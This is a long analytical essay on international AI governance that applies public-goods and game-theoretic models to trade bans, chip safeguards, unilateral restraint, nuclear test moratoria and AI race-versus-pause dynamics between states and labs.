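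Access is also harder to deny. A government can stop local firms from paying for a foreign AI service. It has much less control over the use of a model whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned), because anyone can copy them and run the model locally.

The proposal has a clever answer to the worry that members won't impose the trade bans. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024) distinguishes a basic version, in which each country chooses whether to restrict trade, from a strong one, in which a country must write the restrictions into its law before it can be certified. Under the strong version, countries would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

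In the ten-state trade example with nine members, a member that refused to tax the one outsider's goods would protect trade worth 0.15 and put trade worth 1.2 at risk. But the other eight would have to expel it, and each would lose 0.15 by doing so. They might accept that loss to expel a small economy, but would probably be less willing to expel the United States.

Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could adopt the regime first and that their trade policies would draw in others. This is plausible if the United States, China and the European Union adopt it together. If the United States and China lead rival groups, each may attract smaller trading partners, but neither is likely to draw in the other. China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it restricted rare earth exports during its trade dispute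 with the United States.

### Access to markets

A jurisdiction with a large market can also set conditions by itself. *Legal Provocations for HCI* notes that the draft EU AI Act covered any company that placed AI systems on the EU market, wherever it was based, and foreign companies whose systems' outputs were used in the EU. The Act adopted in 2024 kept this scope.

*Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that governments license private regulators and that companies choose among them. In one example, a facial recognition company can gain access to Canada and Japan by complying with one regulator's audits, or to those countries and the United Arab Emirates by complying with another's. As in the tipping model, a regulator's approval becomes more valuable with each country that recognises it, and the scheme doesn't require the United States and China to agree on technical standards. *Aiming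 for AI Interoperability* (2026) likewise argues that certification can give firms easier access to foreign markets and spare them duplicate checks, but that the international networks for recognising other countries' certificates don't yet cover AI.

Independent AI auditors are only beginning to appear. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists American laws and bills on independent AI audits. In September 2026, California passed a law requiring a registry of AI auditors, with registration by 2029. Connecticut is due to approve up to five verifiers in a pilot scheme, and companies that pass verification can use the result as evidence in civil cases. These laws may reward companies for joining, but they don't yet give foreign governments a reason to join.

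AI companies can also avoid a market's rules more easily than shipowners. An owner can't rebuild a tanker for each port, so one large port's rule affects the whole voyage. A software company can sell a compliant version in one country and a different one elsewhere, or withhold the product. In 2024, Meta withheld some Llama models from the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. A market standard will spread further if complying everywhere is cheaper than maintaining two versions. That is more likely when the standard applies to a model's basic training than when it applies to a filter added at the end.

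A more serious objection is that conditions on market access affect only what somebody wants to sell. A company can develop a dangerous model and use it internally, and a government can build one for its armed forces. Trager and colleagues exclude military and intelligence systems from their proposal. The EU's AI Act also exempts these systems, as well as research and development before a product reaches the market. MARPOL exempts warships, but this mattered little because navies carry little of the world's crude oil. With frontier AI, the exempt systems could be among the most dangerous. Market standards could therefore make commercial AI safer without restraining the development of more capable systems.

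### Safeguards built into chips

Controls on chips also reach developers that don't plan to sell their AI systems, because they too need large numbers of chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would start with a unique ID for each advanced chip and a registry to track the chips.

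Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would go further and put a tamper-resistant processor in each AI chip's housing. The processor could prove what the chip had been doing or prevent it from breaking agreed rules. The safeguard would be part of the equipment, like a tanker's separate ballast tanks, but it would be much harder to check. They propose watching the factories around the clock and closely examining about one finished device in a thousand. Such a sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one compromised device if someone had tampered with 1,000, but only about a 10 per cent chance if they had tampered with 100. Training a large model in secret would require many compromised chips, but stealing an existing model might take only one.

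Governments would also have to trust the safeguard's design. In 2025, Chinese regulators summoned the American chip company Nvidia over suspected backdoors in a chip it sold to China. Nvidia denied there were any. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could design the safeguard together, or that each could supply its own security processor and the chip would lock if the two gave conflicting results. They expect the duplication to raise the overhead, perhaps from 5 to 10 per cent.

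Before the standard took effect, a state could also stockpile chips made without the safeguard. MARPOL required owners of older tankers to add equipment. Aarne and Petrie propose registering older AI chips instead, and these should matter less as newer ones outperform them.

A chip standard could give states a stronger reason to join than a product standard. If a state gains 3 from access to the best chips and loses 2 by accepting the safeguard, it is better off by 1 if it joins, even if no other buyer has. There is then no tipping point for buyers, as long as the suppliers refuse to sell unrestricted chips. But each supplier could profit by selling them to states that other suppliers turn away, and if one large supplier did so, it could remove every buyer's reason to accept the safeguard. The standard therefore depends on cooperation among the states that control chip supply.

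Even united suppliers would face a difficult choice over military use. A government may accept safeguards in commercial data centres but refuse to let a rival help design the chips its armed forces rely on. Exempting military chips would let that government use them to develop the systems that market standards also fail to cover, but refusing to sell it unrestricted chips would give it a strong reason to make its own.

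## Restraint as a public good

Trade bans and chip safeguards can give states a reason to hold back, but they don't settle how many states have to. Restraint isn't a fifth aggregation rule, because how harm combines determines how restraint combines. Barrett's category of mutual restraint therefore leaves the number of states open.

### From harm to restraint

Let M be the highest level of some harmful activity that any state could reach, and let aᵢ be the level that state i chooses. Its restraint is the difference, rᵢ = M − aᵢ. If harm equals the total activity of n states, the harm they avoid by not all going to the maximum is

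nM − (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

so restraint is a summation good. If harm equals the activity of the most extreme state, the harm they avoid is

M − max(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

so restraint is a weakest-link good.

Suppose that M is 10 and five states choose activity levels of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9:

| | Sum of restraint | Smallest restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9 | 27 | 1 |
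| The state at 2 stops | 29 | 1 |
| The four lowest states all stop | 41 | 1 |
| Only the state at 9 cuts back, to 6 | 30 | 4 |

Restraint can also follow the other two aggregation rules. It is a best-shot good if a harmful act needs every state's consent, because one refusal prevents the act. It is a threshold good if harm begins only when total activity passes some level, as when fleets overfish a stock until it collapses.

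Two recent models of competition between AI developers make different assumptions about whose restraint reduces the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) assumes that a catastrophe can start at any lab and destroys what every lab has at stake, so each lab's research adds to the danger. One lab's restraint helps, but much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the risk to two firms depends on how far the leader has gone beyond a safety threshold. Under the proposed pacing scheme, the leader pauses at a chosen distance while the follower keeps racing until it catches up. The follower has no reason to slow down because its restraint would not make either firm safer.

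### Separate risks and shared risks

Suppose that five states each run a project with a 1 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe, and that the projects fail independently. The world escapes only if none of them fails, so the total risk is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 per cent. If one state stops, the risk falls to 3.9 per cent. The table gives the total risk for other cases:

| Projects still running | 1% risk each | 10% risk each | 50% risk each | 50% risk, all fail together |
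|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 41.0% | 96.9% | 50% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 34.4% | 93.8% | 50% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 27.1% | 87.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 19.0% | 75.0% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% | 50% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When each state's risk is small, every state that stops lowers the overall risk by about one percentage point, so restraint is nearly a summation good. When each state's risk is 50 per cent, the first state to stop lowers the overall risk by only 3.1 points, and the last lowers it by 50. Restraint then resembles a weaker-link good, because most of the benefit comes when the last few states stop.

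The size of the risk also changes the game. Suppose that a state loses 4 by stopping and that each state loses 100 in a catastrophe. If each project carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, stopping lowers a state's expected loss from catastrophe by at most 1. The five states therefore face a prisoners' dilemma, in which they all continue although each would be slightly better off if they all stopped.

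At 50 per cent each, a state that stops alone lowers its expected loss by 3.1, which is less than the 4 it gives up. If one other state has already stopped, stopping lowers the expected loss by 6.3, which is more than 4. Everyone continuing and everyone stopping are therefore both equilibria, which makes this a coordination game. If one state stopped, that would be enough to persuade the rest, provided they all believed the 50 per cent figure.

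*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares several powers each accepting a risk of losing control of AI to "global Russian roulette". The comparison suits independent risks, as if each power fired its own gun. But the danger may lie in the technology itself, for example in a flawed method that every project uses. Then either all the projects fail or none does, as in the last column of the table. In that case restraint is a strict weakest-link good, because the harm depends only on whether anyone goes ahead, and stopping four of the five projects achieves nothing.

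Real projects probably face both kinds of risk. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the common method is flawed, and that if it isn't, each project still has its own 1 per cent risk. The total risk from five projects is then 14.4 per cent. An agreement that stops four of them would lower it to 10.9 per cent, removing only about a quarter of the risk. Stopping the fifth would remove the rest.

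### The unilateralist's curse

States rarely know such probabilities, so they have to judge for themselves whether an act is safe. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that restraint can fail even if every actor cares only about the common good. In one of its examples, any of twenty nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead.

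Suppose that an act would do more harm than good, and that each of N actors has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the probability that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each actor independently has a 10 per cent chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 41 per cent with five actors, 65 per cent with ten and 88 per cent with twenty. The group does whatever its most optimistic member thinks best, and the highest of many estimates is likely to be too high even if the average is accurate. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Their example is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. He started a plague of rabbits, as any of the many other people who could have brought them might have done.

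If all five actors rely on the same evidence and so would make the same mistakes, the chance that anyone acts falls from 41 to 10 per cent. Sharing evidence can therefore help, although a mistake would then lead all five to act at once.

Voting helps much more. If the five actors vote and respect the result, at least three have to be wrong before the act goes ahead, which happens less than 1 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a vote among those able to act, but note that this could skew the result, because some countries may have judged the act a bad idea and never acquired the means to do it, leaving them without a vote.

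Scientists have sometimes paused research until they could decide together how to proceed. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers. The moratorium held until participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

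The curse also applies to a treaty that every state must ratify. The requirement protects against one reckless state, but a single mistaken refusal can block a good treaty.

The main objection is historical. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped, and that it isn't clear the world would have been better off had everyone deferred to the group. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against their principle. I find the objection persuasive for scientific ideas and leaks of government secrets, where people can usually recover from a mistake. It is much weaker for acts that could cause a global catastrophe, because a good record so far is weak evidence about a disaster that can happen only once.

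### When one state can act for everyone

Restraint can also fail without any mistakes, because states may want different things. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, examines solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. He puts the cost at roughly $8 billion a year, and says any determined country with even a medium-sized economy could do it if nobody stopped it. He calls the state that wants the most cooling a *free driver*, because it can impose its choice on everyone at little cost to itself.

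If other states can't undo the cooling, the world gets the highest level that any state wants:

y = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

If five equally populous states want 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6 units of cooling, and each can act alone, they will all get 6. Barrett classes geoengineering as a single best effort good, which fits the state that wants 6. For the other four, the good is a limit on cooling, and how much of it they get depends on the state that restrains itself least.

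However, a limit isn't good for everyone. Anomaly criticises Barrett for treating bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods even though people disagree about whether they are desirable. A country facing severe heat could similarly object to a ban on geoengineering. Weitzman coins the word "gob" for something that is good for some people and bad for others.

Weitzman proposes a vote on how much geoengineering to do. Suppose that a state loses 3 for each unit above the level it wants and 1 for each unit below. The five states together lose 60 at level 6, 10 at level 0, and 9 at level 1, which is the best outcome. He proves that with these losses, the best rule requires three-quarters of the votes to raise the level and a quarter to lower it. In the example, four of the five states would vote to go from 0 to 1, but only two would vote to go from 1 to 2.

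The proof gives no reason for the state that wants 6 to obey. Weitzman calls his proposal naive and notes that there are few precedents for binding international votes. The other states could try to buy its consent, since they would gain 56 from lowering the level from 6 to 1 and it would lose only 5. Barrett's summary table, as AI Impacts reproduces it, lists mutual restraint as needing no financing, but in this case payments could help. However, paying one state not to act gives others a reason to acquire the means to act and threaten to use them.

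Weitzman's assumption that nobody can undo the cooling may also be too strong. He notes that the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the Earth by about 0.5°C for only a year or two. A free driver would therefore have to keep sending up particles for decades. Other countries would have time to bargain with it, impose sanctions or attack its aircraft, so acting alone could cost far more than $8 billion a year.

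### Nuclear testing

Restraint from atmospheric nuclear tests is roughly a summation good, because each test adds to the total fallout. Underground tests release much less fallout. The main danger of underground tests is that other states respond with tests of their own, and whether they do depends on who is testing.

In March 1958, the Soviet Union offered to stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did the same. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts that a moratorium began seven months later, after many hurried tests. France tested its first bomb in 1960, but the other three countries kept to the moratorium. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, the United States followed within about two weeks.

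The current moratorium has a similar history. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons testing* notes that China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States have all had declared moratoria since they signed the test-ban treaty in 1996. India, Pakistan and North Korea tested later, which would have destroyed the restraint if it were a strict weakest-link good. But the five older nuclear powers did not resume testing, apparently because each cares much more about what the other four do.

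A test by one of the five would probably be more damaging. According to Lawfare, the danger is that mutual restraint would unravel, rather than any single test. After President Donald Trump spoke of resuming American tests, the European Leadership Network's *Tried and tested* (2025) warned that even one test could set off an arms race. The Stimson Center's *Never a More Important Time to Halt a Nuclear Arms Race* points out that the moratorium has also become more important since the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026.

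Suppose that three rivals could each run tests that do 1 unit of harm, and that if one tested, the other two would follow. The harms still add up, but each rival's restraint now prevents 3 units of harm instead of 1. Fear of this response can also deter the first test. According to Lawfare, China has tested far less than the United States or Russia and has more to learn from new tests, so the other two have a reason not to give it an excuse to test.

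Suspicion alone could start the same chain of responses. The international monitoring system can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, Deep Cuts reports, but it can't settle disputes about much smaller ones without on-site inspections. A government that suspects a rival of small secret tests may decide to resume its own, even if the rival has conducted none.

### Only capable actors count

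Iceland has no nuclear weapons to test, so its promise not to test them makes no one safer. In the formula for restraint, a state that can't raise its activity above some level c has a restraint of at least M − c, whatever it decides. It can be the weakest link only if the others have cut their activity below c.

This makes restraint very different from disease eradication, where the weakest links were often poor or war-torn countries that needed help. In restraint, they are states that have the money and skill to do harm and need a reason not to. There are usually fewer of them. In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett suggests that a treaty may be the wrong tool for a weakest-link good because every country has to take part. This is less of a problem when only a handful of countries can do the harm.

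The number of capable actors depends on how much restraint the others want. In the earlier example, the most active state was at 9, so adding a sixth state that could reach only 4 would not change the highest level. But if the first five all cut back to 2, the sixth would become the weakest link. A strict agreement may therefore need more members than a lenient one.

The number of capable actors grows as technology spreads. Varian shows that weakest-link systems become less reliable as more people join, because the person with the highest cost of effort determines how reliable the system is. Likewise, the more states that can do harm, the more likely it is that one of them finds restraint too costly. States can slow this growth by choosing not to acquire dangerous capabilities. In the example of the unilateralist's curse, reducing the number of capable actors from ten to five would lower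 the chance that someone acts from 65 to 41 per cent.

Some capable actors aren't states. Bostrom and colleagues report that until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the design and published it, because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. An agreement among the four governments would not have stopped the magazine unless the United States could also have restrained its press.

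## Relative advantage and why AI restraint is not a pure public good

A country that holds back on frontier AI may make everyone a little safer, but it also lets its rivals gain on it. More capable systems could bring better weapons, stronger cyber defences and faster economic growth. Countries can't share a lead in AI the way they can share the extra safety, because only one can be ahead.

In the 1980s, the economists Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler studied activities that produce both a public and a private benefit, which they called impure public goods. A country that burns less coal slows warming for everyone and also cleans its own air. Private benefits like this make cooperation easier. In the ten-state climate game, a state loses 0.7 by cutting. If cutting also gave each state cleaner air worth 0.8, every state would cut without a treaty.

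AI restraint also has a private side effect, but it harms the state that holds back, and how much depends on what its rival does. A state that holds back alone may lose its place as a leading power, but if its rival holds back too, neither gains on the other and the harm mostly disappears.

### Relative gains

Political scientists have long argued about how much states care about being ahead. Joseph Grieco claimed in 1988 that a state may refuse a profitable deal because its partner would profit more and become a stronger rival. He expressed this in a formula:

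U = V − k(W − V)

V is what the state gets, W is what its partner gets, and k measures how much the state minds the gap between them. Suppose the state gets 4 from a deal and its partner gets 6. If k is 1, the deal's value to the state is 4 − 1 × (6 − 4) = 2, so it accepts. If k is 3, the value is 4 − 3 × (6 − 4) = −2, so it refuses.

Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that relative gains block cooperation mainly when there are only two states and they care about little else. Suppose a state compares its own gain with the average gain of all the others, and a deal would give it 4 and its rival 6. If they are the only two states, the deal leaves it 2 behind. If there is a third state that gains nothing from the deal, the others' average gain is 3, and the first state comes out 1 ahead. A state that refuses a deal because its rival would gain more also gives up the advantage it would have gained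 over states outside the deal.

Robert Powell argued in the same year that states worry about a rival's gains when the rival could later use those gains to do harm, even if they don't value being ahead for its own sake. Both arguments fit frontier AI well, since two countries lead its development and its military uses could be considerable.

### A two-state game

Two equally capable states can each race towards much more powerful AI or hold back. Mutual restraint is worth 4 to each. Winning the race is worth 10, losing it is worth 0, and each state loses 20 if there is a disaster. If either state races, the chance of disaster is p. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

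| What a state gets | Formula | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 10 − 30p | 7 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | −20p | −2 | −6 |
| Both race | 5 − 25p | 2.5 | −2.5 |

If its rival holds back, a state does best by holding back too as long as 4 ≥ 10 − 30p, or p ≥ 0.2. If its rival races, holding back doesn't lower p, because the danger here depends on the least restrained state. Racing is then better by 5(1 − p), however large the risk.

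Above 0.2, the states therefore face a coordination game, in which they could settle on either mutual restraint or a race. Between 0.04 and 0.2, they face a prisoners' dilemma. Below 0.04, both prefer a race to mutual restraint, so an agreement to hold back would benefit neither.

Even in the coordination game, a state needs some trust in its rival. At p = 0.25, it should hold back only if it thinks the rival is more than 71 per cent likely to do the same. The threshold falls to 54 per cent at p = 0.3 and 22 per cent at p = 0.5. Restraint is easier to sustain when the danger is greater, provided both states recognise the danger.

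Concern about relative gains makes restraint harder. Under Grieco's formula, a state that races alone values its lead over other states as well as its own payoff, and k measures how much weight it gives to that lead. The risk at which restraint becomes a best reply rises from 0.2 to 0.31 when k = 0.5, and to 0.4 when k = 1.

### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early formal model of an AI race. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability equal to its safety level.

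A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team is indifferent between a disaster and its rival winning safely.

Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team must choose a safety level at least Δ lower, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e), where e is enmity. The leader can prevent a challenge by keeping s no higher than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. With the same lead and enmity of 1, the chance is 80 per cent.

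According to the abstract of *Racing to the precipice*, more teams or more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, information about other teams can also increase it. In the example, the leader lowers its safety level because it knows how close the second team is.

The model leaves little room for restraint. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, a disaster gives every team a payoff of 0, and losing never gives a team less than that. The teams also can't agree to stop. The model shows how rivalry erodes caution, but we can't use it to work out whether states that fear a disaster more than defeat would race at all.

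### A pause out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that can race towards artificial superintelligence (ASI) or pause. In the model, a disaster can be much worse than losing the race. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence.

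In their model, a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose C if there is a disaster. A state that races and wins causes a disaster 15 per cent of the time, a figure based loosely on surveys of researchers, while a state that pauses and wins never causes one. The parameter σ governs how much a burst of speed improves the odds of winning. At σ = 0.1, racing against an equally matched rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

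Their formulas give these thresholds for two equal states:

| | Pausing is the best reply to a pause if C is at least | Pausing is the best reply to racing if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if a disaster is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause can hold, but each state pauses only if it expects the other to. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of trust. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does, because a pausing state still has an 18 per cent chance of winning and thereby preventing the disaster.

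Unequal states can end up in a fourth situation, which the paper calls subversion. If one state's lead gives it an 88 per cent chance of winning when both pause, and C is 2, that state pauses even if its rival doesn't. The rival races because cutting corners is its only real hope of winning, and it joins the pause only once C reaches about 3.6.

The word "moratorium" is a little misleading here, because when both states pause, one of them still develops superintelligence safely and collects the winner's advantage. An agreement that froze both states where they are would probably be better for the laggard and worse for the leader than this kind of pause. The paper also describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in its equations somebody always builds it. A larger σ means that luck matters more and speed matters less.

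They argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing opinion polls, open letters from researchers and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023. This is better evidence of public and expert opinion than of how governments would weigh a disaster against a strategic lead. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on the paper from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, they accept that current investment suggests the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the drawbacks.

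### When rivals can respond

In these models, each side chooses once and can't react to the other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let two firms change speed at any time. They wrote the paper after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the AI industry to "pace the frontier". They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

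Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Research raises the safety threshold at a fixed speed g, and once the leading firm passes the threshold, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. When both firms are at the threshold, pacing means advancing together at speed g.

The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which racing brings on a disaster.\* The last column uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5:

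| Hazard | Which strategies are equilibria | Range in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting pacing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing at all times | Above 1 |

\*If the hazard changes during a race, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant hazard that would make racing equally profitable.

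In the low-hazard region, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, much as in the two-state game with p below 0.04. They don't face a prisoners' dilemma, because a firm that speeds up gains no lead if its rival sees this and follows at once. Racing may still be terrible for everyone else, since the firms count only their own lost profits.

In the middle region, both firms prefer pacing but could still end up racing. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead sees its payoff fall from 0.345 to 0.340 if it slows down temporarily and its rival never does, so it would rather keep racing.

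Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a time even if its rival keeps racing, because both firms are safer until the rival catches up. In the two-state game, the states start level, so one that holds back alone can't make both safer in this way.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall to 0.2 and 0.4. A constant hazard of 0.3, which previously meant a race, then allows pacing as well. Patience also helps, because a patient firm gives more weight to the dangers later in a race.

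All this assumes that each firm can see the other's progress. The paper also considers firms that hide their newest models until release. If the delay is L, a firm can race unnoticed for that long and build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts. Pacing still can't last in the low-hazard region, while above the upper cutoff it can last however long the delay is. In between, if the hazard always stays below the upper cutoff, pacing can last only if the delay is short enough.

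The limit on the delay can be very tight. Suppose the unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to add one unit of capability, and firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. The paper's formula then allows a delay of up to 0.61 if the constant hazard is 0.9, but only 0.09 if it is 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the delay.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can't resume development once they stop. If monitoring is very noisy, a firm that stops can't count on its rival noticing in time to stop too. Racing until disaster strikes can then be an equilibrium, although perfect transparency would rule it out. When each firm has little confidence that its rival is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of confidence, the firms may either stop immediately or race until disaster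 strikes.

Aarne and Petrie apply similar reasoning to states that have already agreed to limit AI. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and the value of both defeat and disaster at 0. If winning is worth U, the risk of disaster in a race is p, and the first state to cheat wins with probability q, cheating doesn't pay as long as

U × (1 − p) × q < 1

With U = 1.5 and p = 0.1, a state needs a 74 per cent chance of winning for cheating to be worthwhile. With U = 2, it needs only 56 per cent. Quick detection keeps q close to one half, but that may not be enough to deter states that value victory highly. These thresholds assume that defeat is as bad as disaster, so they understate how tempting cheating would be for a state that expected to survive defeat.

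### How long a pause can last

Chips keep improving and accumulating during a pause, so a state that cheats late can catch up faster than one that cheats early. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works out how this affects an agreement between a leading country and a follower six months behind.

The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, the follower has less and less to learn as it closes the gap, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. But if both countries stop and the follower later resumes in secret, it catches up in 8.6 months if it resumes a year into the pause and in 5.7 months if it resumes two years in. The leader has to discover the breach and respond within that time.

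Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond and 1 if the rival finds out in time and resumes its own programme. Cheating is therefore no better than pausing once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32 per cent, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

Achieving that 32 per cent chance costs more as the time to respond shrinks. The necessary monitoring costs each country about 0.86 at the start of the pause and 1.8 after two years. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing. The monitoring cost exceeds this gain once the response time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

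| Change from the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

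Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, and so more valuable, without speeding up a secret programme. The planned pause lasts 36 months. By month 31.8, so little of it remains that the leader would restart before a cheat could catch up, so deterrence doesn't fail at that point.

The follower with equal computing power is still six months behind, but it relies on its own research and can catch up in 4.4 months. Countries that are more alike therefore need better or cheaper monitoring to begin a pause at all.

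A greater danger doesn't always make an agreement last longer. The main example assumes a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe if both countries race, while the wider scenario that Gan simulates assumes 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, the leader would rather stay paused than resume after a breach, so its threat to resume isn't credible. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4.

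These dates are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has measured how much governments value a lead, and Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs. A country that cheats despite a 32 per cent chance of discovery also escapes detection 68 per cent of the time, a risk few defence ministries would accept. In the main simulation, however, a follower that overtakes the paused leader still loses the race after the leader restarts. The shrinking response time is therefore decisive only if a country could exploit a temporary lead.

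### When a lead seems worth the risk

Opponents of a pause often argue that the lead would not be temporary. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Roussel and colleagues quote, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should reach superintelligence first and use its lead to make the world safer.

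In the two-state game, raising the value of winning from 10 to 30 raises the risk of disaster at which restraint becomes a best reply to restraint from 20 to 52 per cent. If winning is still worth 10 but losing the race is as bad as a disaster, the threshold stays at 20 per cent, but a state needs more trust to hold back. At a 30 per cent risk of disaster, it has to think its rival is at least 78 per cent likely to hold back, up from 54 per cent.

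Aschenbrenner also challenges the assumption that the risk is the same whoever races. A leader with time to spare could use it on safety, whereas a desperate follower might not. Gan's simulation gives this some support. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months to do safety research, the risk of a global catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 per cent. But these figures assume that the danger from the follower ends once the leader reaches its goal. If the follower carries on, the risk falls only from 99 to 94 per cent.

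The leader would therefore have to stop its rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* questions whether the United States could get that far without China starting a preventive war, and whether it could then intimidate or disarm China at an acceptable cost. A monopoly on such powerful AI could also help a would-be dictator at home.

The pursuit of a lead can itself create much of the risk. In a related model of three competing labs, Gan separates the prize for being fast from each lab's neglect of the harm it could do to the others:

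| | Share of computing power spent on advancing AI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The labs race | 50% | 75% |
| Each lab counts the harm to all, but the prize remains | 3.1% | 33% |
| No prize for speed, but each lab counts only its own loss | 0.33% | 12% |
| The labs coordinate fully | 0.06% | 6% |

In this example, getting the labs to consider one another's losses would help a great deal, but removing the prize would help more. The inputs are again illustrative. An agreement that reduced what a country could gain by being first, for example by sharing the benefits of AI, might therefore encourage restraint as much as better information about the danger would.

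Both sides in this debate tend to assume that the rivals see the same game. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the states in their analysis hold the same beliefs about the cost of losing control. If one state puts the risk of disaster at 30 per cent and the other at 10 per cent, only the first is in a coordination game. The second will race whatever the first does. If the first knows this, it will race too, even though it would have kept to an agreement.

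States may also disagree about how much they would gain from reaching superintelligence first. China's "AI Plus" plan of 2025 emphasises spreading AI through industry and public services. A Chinese government that cared mainly about this might see much less to gain than the case for a decisive lead assumes. The United States could then start a race by preparing for one. But the US government can't easily verify what Chinese leaders want, and a state planning to race would have good reason to sound uninterested.

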